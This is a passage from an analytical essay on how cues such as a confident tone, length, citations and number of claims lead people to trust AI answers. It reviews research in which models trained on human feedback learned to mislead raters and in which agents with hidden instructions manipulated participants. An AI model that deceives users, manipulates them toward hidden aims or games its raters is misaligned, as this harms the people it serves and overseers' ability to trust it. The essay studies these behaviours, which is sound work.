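Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training, fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) out of about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it classified 86 to 88 per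 cent as no longer containing enough to answer the question. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. The reading model often couldn't find the right answer, and wouldn't have been rewarded for it anyway, so it could learn little except to argue well.

They then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. According to their post on ICLR Blogposts, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, where the original experiment had found no improvement. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but it did not repeat the pattern they had seen with the original code, in which accuracy fell as reward rose. The original result seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

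Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack the full picture too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this. Their complaint is fair, but the correction also helps show when training makes a cue stop tracking the truth. The original reading task was close to having no checking at all, and the model learned to sound right. With the passages restored, the model could learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could recognise correct answers. Commercial training presumably lies somewhere in between, depending on how hard the questions are to check.

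Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study in the new experiment, so it is unknown whether people would have caught the mistakes that remained. A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become more convincing. Suppose wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 in every 100, but people accepted 70 per cent of them instead of 47. People would then believe fewer wrong answers overall, about 20 rather than 24, but would be less likely to notice any particular mistake.

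The programming results are less affected. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but the reward was exactly what the paper describes. Nobody has published a replication of that experiment without these faults.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

If raters favour certain features, models that display them will rank higher when rankings are based on those raters' votes. Developers use such rankings to evaluate and advertise their models, so they have a reason to care about long answers and attractive formatting even if they never train on the votes. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, has tried to separate these features from the rest of an answer's quality. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains the method, which first appeared in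 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).

The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β, chosen so that the strengths fit the votes as well as possible. The probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The adjusted version adds a term for style:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The method treats the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases the same way, and estimates all the strengths and style effects together.

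Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's answers are 600 tokens long and B's are 200. Then *z* is 0.5. If γ were 0.8, A would win about 60 per cent of the votes. The ordinary ranking would rate A as stronger, while the adjusted one would correct for length and rank the models equally.

Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and on the hardest questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. These models are long out of date, but the changes show how much presentation can affect a ranking.

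In Brunswik's terms, the adjustment is meant to remove the effect of cue use from the ranking. It doesn't measure cue validity, which would require checking whether the longer answers were better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right, so the adjustment could take away credit the model deserves. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar problem in training. Methods that reduced reward models' bias toward longer answers also made them worse at predicting people's preferences, especially for questions where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

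The adjustment is also limited to the features on its list. LMArena later added emojis and positive or negative tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more emotionally expressive. A developer who can no longer gain from length may look for something else that voters like. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias in training similarly redirects the pressure to others. Even a perfect adjustment would only make the ranking fairer. Someone reading a single answer would still see its full length and formatting, and would have no more reason than before to trust them.

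### Models selected for persuasion

The raters in these studies were trying to identify good answers, but developers can also reward a model simply for changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, on what makes models persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for up to ten turns, and rated it again. The models had instructions to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation.

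The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasive strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence. Facts worked best: models told to use them moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told just to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, including moral appeals, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

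Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect.

They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training those models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

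Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers on a sample. But the more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made over 25 claims per conversation, 62 per cent of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, 78 per cent of them accurate. Participants in the first group therefore received more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, roughly 15 and 10 per conversation, compared with at most about 8 and 2 in the second.

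The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims, and that listeners respond to a mistaken claim much as they do to a correct one.

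### AI against expert persuaders

If the number of claims matters so much, a model should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with talented or professional persuaders, including the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

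The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. The AI moved people 5.6 points more than the tournament winners did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. In a separate experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. All these conversations were in writing, which suits a language model better than a debater.

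Many of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they used 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. This small gain is at most weak evidence against the idea that claims persuade, because the debaters added only 1.6 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would predict a gain of about half a point.

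In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a more revealing test, the researchers limited the AI to replies of about the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster, rather than by arguing better with the same number of words. But the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

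### Many claims as a cue or as reasons

A list of facts can persuade someone in two ways. She may weigh the facts themselves. For example, if a policy has cut hospital waiting times in other countries, that is a reason to support it here. Or she may give little thought to any of the facts and take their number as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, or that the case must be strong. The cue validity account applies only in the second case.

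The number of claims may be a fair cue when people argue. Someone who can cite 25 facts in favour of a policy has probably studied it, but a model can produce 25 facts for either side on request. The 2025 experiments randomly selected which conversations had instructions to use facts, so the additional claims were no sign that the position was a good one.

The existing results fit both explanations. People responded similarly to accurate and inaccurate claims, which might suggest that they ignored the content, but people who carefully considered every claim would do the same if they couldn't tell which were false. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. They had more to learn from the facts, but they were also less able to judge them and so had more reason to go by how many there were. Limiting the AI to short replies left it less room both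 to give reasons and to look knowledgeable.

Researchers could separate the two by telling people how many facts an adviser had offered without showing them the facts, much as Zhou and colleagues hid their agent's answers in the trivia game. If people moved further towards an adviser who had offered 25 facts than towards one who had offered three, the number itself must have influenced them. Researchers could also show people the facts but explain that a coin toss had decided which side the adviser had to find 25 facts for. That should weaken the cue, but a careful reader would also give one-sided evidence less weight, so a smaller effect wouldn't prove that the cue had influenced people.

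A third experiment would keep the number of claims fixed and vary their relevance. The invalid explanations in Danry and colleagues' study come close to this, and they persuaded people only a little. If relevant claims added 0.3 points each and irrelevant but equally specific ones added 0.1, about a third of the effect would appear to come from the cue. That would probably be an underestimate, because a listener who notices that a claim is irrelevant may also conclude that the speaker doesn't know the subject.

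## Measuring cue validity when people use AI

Varying the number or relevance of an adviser's claims would show how much each feature influences people, but not whether it correlates with the truth in the answers they normally get. Most research on AI answers measures only influence or only correlation with the truth. Audits check citations without measuring whether people believe them, and experiments measure people's belief in answers whose cues the researchers assigned. Brunswik's lens model puts both measurements on the same scale, and an equation that later psychologists derived from it shows how each contributes to a person's accuracy.

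### The lens model equation

In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots, then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) reports a median correlation of 0.47. That figure alone doesn't explain why the clinicians weren't more accurate. The responses may have contained little information about intelligence, or the clinicians may have relied on the wrong features or used the right ones inconsistently.

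The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates these explanations. As *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* sets out, the analysis starts from two weighted sums of the same cues, one that best predicts the truth and one that best predicts a person's judgments. The equation is:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth.
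- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the truth and the sum that best predicts it. It shows how much the cues together could tell anyone.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the person's judgments and the sum that best predicts them. It shows how consistently she uses the cues.
- *G* is the correlation between the two sums. It equals 1 if she weights the cues in the proportions that best predict the truth.
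- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It reflects anything she knows that the sums don't capture.

The first half of the equation is the accuracy she gains through the cues, and the second half is what she gains in other ways. The equation also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right and whether she believes it, as long as both sums come from ordinary least-squares regression.

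As an example, take a woman who judges a chatbot's answers partly by three cues, which for simplicity are uncorrelated with one another.

| Cue | Validity | Use | Validity × use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Length | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Link to a relevant page | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

With uncorrelated cues, *R*ₑ is the square root of the sum of the squared validities, or about 0.32. The same calculation for use gives an *R*ₛ of 0.7. The first half of the equation is the total of the last column, 0.09, so *G* is about 0.41. If *C* is 0.1, the second half adds about 0.07, and her achievement is 0.16.

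If she were just as consistent but weighted the cues in proportion to their validity, *G* would rise to 1 and her achievement to 0.29. If the developer instead made the chatbot's tone track its accuracy, with a validity of 0.4, her achievement would rise to 0.39 without any change in her habits, because she already relies on tone more than on any other cue. In this example, Levy is right that repairing the cue helps more than retraining the person.

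*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of only 0.08 for *C* in earlier research and leaves it out of the analysis. Leaving out *C* would be risky with AI answers. The judges in many lens model studies saw little except a profile listing the cues, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's answer also sees its claims. If she understands the subject well enough to raise *C* to 0.5, her achievement in the example rises from 0.16 to 0.43, although she is no better at using the three cues.

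### Why one experiment is not enough

The obvious experiment is to show people right and wrong answers, each in two versions, with the cue and without it. Participants are assigned versions at random, so any difference in belief must come from the cue. But the cue now appears on exactly half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its validity is zero, whatever it was outside the experiment. Suppose a chatbot ordinarily sounds confident in 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, and gives equal numbers of each. Its tone then has a validity of about 0.44, so it is sensible for users to rely on it, but in the experiment they would seem to be relying on a worthless cue.

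Experiments that assign citations or phrases such as "I am not sure" at random therefore can't show that people are wrong to rely on these cues in ordinary use. Brunswik made a similar complaint about the psychology of the 1930s, which studied perception largely through illusions. Illusions help show which cues people rely on to see, because they break the cues' usual connection with the world. But a psychologist who studied only illusions would greatly underestimate how well people normally see. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sampled people, so that cues kept their natural relation to the truth. He called this representative design. Kaufmann and colleagues regret that many later studies of judgment cite Brunswik but don't use representative design.

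A representative sample of real exchanges isn't enough by itself either. Suppose that people believe 80 per cent of a chatbot's confident answers and only 50 per cent of its hesitant ones. The confident answers may also be longer and better argued, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gap the tone caused. If an experiment changes only the tone and finds a gap of 10 points, the other 20 probably come from features that usually accompany a confident tone. The before-and-after studies of job applications have this weakness too, because nobody assigned the letters at random. Testing the second condition of the cue validity account, which is about the cue's natural relation to the truth, takes a sample, and testing the third, which is about what the cue causes, takes an experiment.

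### A study in two parts

The first part of such a study would measure validity. Researchers would have to choose an environment, such as the questions about medicines that British adults ask a particular chatbot in a particular month. They would then draw exchanges at random from users who had agreed to take part. A ready-made test would be easier to obtain, but its questions are usually harder or tidier than the ones people ask. Developers often update their models, so any estimate needs a date.

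Researchers would need a second sample of answers, taken from the environment where people learned to trust the cue. Without it, they could show that a confident tone is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy, but not that it was ever a good guide to anyone else's accuracy. The second sample could come from pharmacists answering the same questions as the chatbot, in their own words and without knowing what the study was about.

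Next, experts would check whether each answer was right. They should see only its claims, rewritten in plain language, because a polished or confident answer could sway them as well. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a wrong answer. They might count only mistakes that could change what a patient does, since a long answer can contain one trivial slip. Users' satisfaction would be a poor substitute, because the cues may have produced it.

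Other people, who don't know which answers are right, would then code the cues. Two coders should rate each answer independently, because careless coding makes a cue look less valid than it is. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a true validity of 0.4 will appear as 0.32 (0.4 × √0.64). When Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected 31 lens model studies for measurement error and similar problems, their estimates of the equation's components went up.

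The sample would have to be large. With 1,000 independent exchanges, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a sample of that size could rule out a strong cue but not a weak one. If the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, those exchanges will include only about 50 wrong answers, and an estimate that half of them sounded confident could be off by 14 percentage points. Researchers could look for additional wrong answers, as long as they gave these less weight when calculating validity.

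The second part would measure how much people use the cue. Researchers would randomly select some of the same exchanges and edit them to make two versions of each answer, one with the cue and one without, that make the same claims. New participants would each see one version, say how likely it was to be right, and decide whether to act on it or look it up. The average difference in responses between the two versions would be the effect of the cue.

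One session would not show whether people adjust how much they rely on a chatbot's tone, so participants should come back over several weeks. For some, the chatbot's confidence would track its accuracy about as well as a pharmacist's does, and for the others it would be uninformative. Half of each group would find out afterwards which answers had been right. If people adjust, those with the uninformative chatbot should come to rely on its tone less than the others do. Those who never found out which answers were right would probably be more like ordinary users.

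Learning this could take a while even with feedback. Someone with a perfect memory would need about 24 answers to tell a validity of 0.4 from zero by the usual statistical standard, and about 96 to tell 0.2 from zero. Few people keep track of 96 answers about medicines, so a short experiment that found no adjustment would not show that people can't adjust.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

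If a cue makes people believe more of a chatbot's answers, they may have become better at recognising right answers, or just more willing to believe any answer. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which assumes that each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression on the reader. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers make a stronger impression than some right ones. The reader accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold.

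Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impression of right answers and that of wrong ones, in standard deviations. One calculates it from the rates at which she accepts each kind:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

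Suppose a confident phrase raises the acceptance of right answers from 70 to 85 per cent and of wrong ones from 40 to 60 per cent. Calculated from unrounded values, *d*′ is about 0.78 both without the phrase (0.52 + 0.25) and with it (1.04 − 0.25). The phrase has lowered readers' threshold for accepting an answer without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who looked at the raw percentages might conclude that discrimination had got worse, because the gap between them shrank from 30 points to 25.

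Whether the lower threshold is harmful depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right half of the time, readers judge 65 per cent of answers correctly without the phrase and 62.5 per cent with it. If it is right nine times out of ten, the phrase raises their accuracy from 69 to 80.5 per cent. The phrase raises accuracy by 15 points on right answers and lowers it by 20 on wrong ones, so it helps readers overall only if the chatbot is right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

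It also depends on how often the phrase appears in right and wrong answers. The experiment set these rates in advance, but the sample of real exchanges would show what they are in ordinary use. The table combines the rates from real exchanges with the experiment's results, assuming that readers respond to the phrase as they did in the experiment.

| Answers that contain the phrase | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
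|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| All | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |
| 60% of right, 60% of wrong | 79% | 52% | 0.76 |
| 80% of right, 40% of wrong | 82% | 48% | 0.97 |

Readers have the same habit in every row, but it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only in the last row, where the phrase is a valid cue. When the phrase appears in only some answers, and equally often in right and wrong ones, it does slightly more harm than when the chatbot always uses it, because it varies regardless of whether the answer is right.

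### Uninformative cues that deserve trust

A chatbot might always sound confident and be right 95 per cent of the time. Because its tone never varies, the tone can't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If people trust the chatbot because of its tone, and a confident tone is normally a good cue in other speakers, all three conditions of the cue validity account seem to hold. But it would be strange to call this manipulation, because the chatbot is as reliable as it sounds and users are right to believe it.

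The mistake is to treat an uninformative cue as a misleading one. To find out whether a cue misleads people, one has to compare how sure they are with how sure they ought to be. Suppose that readers give an answer a 75 per cent chance of being right when its tone is neutral and a 90 per cent chance when its tone is confident. Two chatbots that always sound confident then have opposite effects:

| Chatbot | Answers that are right | Error in neutral tone | Error in confident tone | Change |
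|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 95% | 20 points | 5 points | −15 |
| Unreliable | 60% | 15 points | 30 points | +15 |

The confident tone is an equally valid cue in both chatbots, but it moves readers closer to the right level of trust in the first and further from it in the second.

The second condition should therefore use the miscalibration a cue adds rather than the cue's validity. If *t* is the share of statements with the cue that are true, *b*₁ is the probability people assign to these statements being true, and *b*₀ is the probability they would assign without the cue, the added miscalibration is |*b*₁ − *t*| − |*b*₀ − *t*|. The condition holds when this is clearly greater than zero. The value of *t* comes from the sample of exchanges, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ come from the experiment.

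This version also covers cues that are informative but exaggerated, such as the forecasts of the model that predicted it would settle 62 per cent of its geometry conjectures but settled only 10 per cent. It also covers cues that make people doubt something true. A fake institute that lowers a reader's confidence in a well-established finding from 90 to 60 per cent adds to her error just as much as persuading her of something false would.

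Participants would have to state probabilities, because the share of answers they accept doesn't show how sure they are. Someone who correctly gives every answer from the reliable chatbot a 95 per cent chance of being right may sensibly accept them all. She isn't overconfident, though she will accept 50 wrong answers in every 1,000. To identify those, she would need a cue with some validity, so validity is still worth measuring.

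An overall average can also hide low accuracy on particular subjects. A chatbot that is right 99 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of its questions, and 60 per cent of the time on the rest, is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. If the rest are about drug doses, a patient who trusts the overall figure will expect about 5 per cent of the answers on doses to be wrong, when 40 per cent are. Researchers should calculate the added miscalibration separately for each subject where accuracy is likely to differ.

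Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, propose a similar standard for designers of AI systems. They call a cue warranted if the designer uses it truthfully, if it reflects a real quality of the model, and if it leads users to well-calibrated trust. They consider heuristics indispensable, so they want designers to encourage "founded heuristics", which usually hold for the people and situation in question, rather than stop people from using heuristics at all.

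One of their examples is a user's habit of thinking well of an AI system that agrees with her. They regard this as unfounded for novices but possibly acceptable for experts, and a calculation supports them. Suppose the system is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. If she is an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, the system's answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right when they agree and a 21 per cent chance when they disagree. If she is a novice who is guessing, it has a 70 per cent chance either way. Agreement is therefore a useful cue only for the expert, which is a good reason to report validity separately for experts and novices.

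Liao and Sundar suggest testing calibration by changing the model's real quality and checking whether users' trust changes with it. The reliable chatbot would fail this test. If an update reduced its accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent but left its tone unchanged, users who relied on the tone would trust it as much as before. The tone adds no miscalibration today only because the model happens to be good. Schmidt would say that relying on the tone isn't a fully rational procedure, because it would stop working if circumstances changed slightly.

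They also recommend cues that are expensive to provide, such as certification by an established review board, because a company with a poor product is less likely to afford them. They acknowledge that this would put small companies at a disadvantage. A developer can give a bad model a confident tone at no extra cost, so on this argument there is little to ensure that a confident tone indicates a good model.

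### Cues people use and cues that work

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) compared the cues people use to judge whether AI wrote a text with the cues that work, though it didn't test whether people could judge if the text was true. The researchers collected real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru, generated similar ones with versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and asked participants which were which. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, practically the same as guessing.

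But participants agreed with one another more than chance would explain, so they weren't guessing. To find out what they relied on, Jakesch and colleagues measured features of the profiles and ran two regressions, one predicting whether participants suspected AI and the other whether AI had actually written the profile. The table gives some of the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature went with a higher chance of suspicion or AI authorship, and a ratio below 1 means a lower chance.

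| Feature | Suspected of being AI | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Unusual word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Repetition and nonsense were good cues, but participants used them far too little. They took long words and bad grammar as signs of AI, when both were more common in profiles written by people. They also took mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though these did not help to tell the two apart. A rule that used only other people's ratings of nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8 per cent of the time. In terms of the lens model, *R*ₑ was modest but above zero, and participants failed to use most of that predictability because *G* was low.

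Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these habits. They generated many more profiles, used the regressions and a language model to predict which ones people would think were human-written, and kept the top fifth. Participants judged 65.7 per cent of these profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written. The researchers achieved this by selecting among the generated profiles, without improving the model that wrote them or telling it to deceive anyone.

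One group learned after every profile whether they had been right, and did no better than the rest. This is some evidence that people don't adjust quickly, but each participant rated only 12 profiles, too few to learn such weak cues. Both models are also long out of date, so the particular cues in the table may no longer work.

The method is still a good precedent, because the researchers sampled real profiles and estimated validity and use on the same texts. A study of accuracy would be harder. The researchers knew for certain who had written each profile, whereas someone has to check whether each medical answer is right. They also chose to make half of the profiles AI-generated. Fixing the share of right answers in the same way would be harmless for comparing cues, but measuring calibration requires the natural share.

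### What manipulation studies record

Researchers who study manipulation by AI have mostly measured things other than cue validity. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four elements in definitions of manipulation: whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether the system intends to influence them, whether they are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. The paper reports that no method for demonstrating manipulation is broadly accepted and that each element is hard to measure. Evidence of intent may require access to a system's goals and its picture of the world, which aren't readily accessible in language models. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Identifying harm requires knowing how people would have changed without the system and deciding which changes are bad.

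Added miscalibration avoids some of these difficulties. Measuring it requires no theory of what the model intends, and random assignment shows what people would have believed without the cue. Its notion of harm is also fairly uncontroversial, since hardly anyone wants to be surer of an answer than its accuracy warrants. But it works only for questions that experts can settle. If a chatbot changes someone's mind about whether taxes should go up, much of the change concerns values, and we again face Carroll and colleagues' problem of deciding which changes are bad.

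The largest evaluation so far is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their views on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Most then discussed the topic with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side, while a control group read cards that also favoured one side. The instructions either told the model to use manipulative tactics or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants rated their views again and could back them with money, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

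Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation partly as "circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason, which is close to the bypassing account. So they counted eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. They call these "manipulative cues", but most are not cues to accuracy. An appeal to guilt, for example, isn't normally a sign that the speaker is right. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. Yet the instruction did not significantly affect how often the model changed people's views on policy.

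Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with people moving towards its position, while those in which it disparaged other groups were more likely to. These correlations don't show what the tactics caused, since the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. An experiment that added or removed the tactic would show its effect, as it would for a confident phrase.

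None of the study's outcome measures covers whether the model's claims were true. This would have been hard to check for the funds and supplements, because the researchers had invented them. The result would look the same whether a participant switched funds because of a sound argument or an empty one. The results also depend on the choice of control group. In the health experiment, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did, perhaps because the cards presented their arguments as focus group reviews. So the study measures persuasion relative to another one-sided source, not how far participants ended up from the truth.

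In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States. An estimate of how much people rely on a cue in one country may therefore be wrong for another, even if the chatbot gives the same answers in both.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring error because they decided in advance which of four options was best in each scenario. Their 233 participants discussed financial or emotional problems with one of three AI agents. One tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological strategies. In the emotional scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one.

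Sabour and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had been helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4 per cent found the agent with only a hidden aim helpful, and 87.1 per cent found the agent that really tried to help helpful. If a person were equally likely to meet either agent, she couldn't tell which one she had met from finding it helpful. This is almost a lens model result, but it doesn't identify the features that gave people this impression. The study also recorded how often the third agent used each strategy, and found that in emotional conversations it relied most on making people feel good. We would need to know how often the helpful agent did the same to tell whether that was a warning sign.

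Discrimination also matters in studies of how to protect people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics as they occur and explains the hidden aims they may serve. Of 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice, those who saw the labels moved 78 per cent less towards its aim. But the agent had a harmful aim in every conversation, so anything that made people generally suspicious would have looked like a success. If the labels also made people reject good advice from an honest agent that happened to flatter them, *d*′ might not have changed. Smith and colleagues know that warnings can cause indiscriminate distrust, and a third group with an honest agent would have tested for it.

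Researchers could learn more from the conversations these studies have already collected. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to publish their data, and many claims about public policy can be checked. Researchers could rate how confident the model sounded in each reply, check its claims, and calculate whether claims in the confident replies were more often true. The estimate would apply to a model instructed to argue for one side, which may sound surer of its weak arguments than a chatbot simply answering a question.

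## Whether the proposal picks out manipulation

Suppose a study found that a chatbot's confident tone makes its users much too sure of its answers. People could accept the result and still disagree about whether the tone manipulates anyone. Under the cue validity account, the tone is manipulative if a confident tone is normally reliable, is unreliable here, and changed the users' minds. Whether the account is right depends on how well these conditions fit the influences that people have good reason to call manipulative.

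### The cases side by side

| Cue | Evidence that it was once valid | Validity now | What detached it | What the influencer knew or intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price of turquoise | Common experience | None for the repriced stones | A misread note, later a policy | Nothing at first, later everything |
| Official-sounding medical body | Common experience | Falls as impostors multiply | Imitation | Founders chose the name, perhaps sincerely |
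| Tailored job proposal | Predicted good work before ChatGPT | About zero by 2024 | AI writing tools | Applicants know how little they read |
| Witness's confidence | Very accurate at a fair first lineup | Low at trial | Encouraging remarks | Witness and officer may be sincere |
| Chatbot's confident wording | Human confidence, in some settings | Weak in the older models tested | Perhaps raters' preferences | No known plan to mislead |
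| Chatbot's warmth | None | Slightly negative across models | Training for a warm style | Companies want users to like it |
| Chatbot's agreement | Follows if an adviser judges independently | Weak in commercial models | Agreeing without judging | No known plan to mislead |
| Citation | Common experience | Some, but less than it seems | Citing pages that don't support the claim | Companies may know how few readers check |
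| Program passes simple tests | A fair sign before training | Weaker after training | A reward for passing easy tests | Researchers were imitating hurried raters |
| Large number of facts | Common experience | None if the side was assigned | Instructions to argue one side | Researchers wanted to persuade |

Nobody has measured how reliable most of these cues were before they supposedly stopped tracking the truth. The exceptions are tailored proposals, eyewitness confidence and, for one small model, simple tests of programs. For the other cues, the claim that they are normally reliable rests on common sense, which was wrong about ease of reading, since unfamiliar statements felt no easier to read when they were true.

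The last column varies most, yet nothing in it affects the account's verdicts.

### A sincere witness

When an officer's encouraging remark has inflated a sincere witness's confidence, a defender of the account has to say that something influenced the jurors manipulatively even though nobody manipulated them. Some philosophers do separate manipulative influence from acts of manipulation, although drawing the distinction here sounds like a way of avoiding the problem.

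In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that manipulating and being manipulated need different definitions. On his view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the result would have been just as terrible, but he would not have been manipulated.

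The witness whose confidence was inflated is like the dream unless somebody wronged the jurors. An officer who breaks the rules for lineups by making the inflating remark arguably wrongs them, because they are entitled to testimony that the police haven't spoiled. An officer who made the same remark before anyone knew its effect probably didn't. So two juries could hear equally misleading testimony, and only one would have been manipulated. Cue validity is the same in both trials, so it can't distinguish them. The proposal is therefore too broad unless it also includes a condition on how the cue came to be misleading and who was responsible.

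### Nagging, guilt and genuine titles

The proposal is also too narrow, because it leaves out manipulation by nagging. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his wishes plain. The parent who finally buys it to get some peace has not come to believe anything false.

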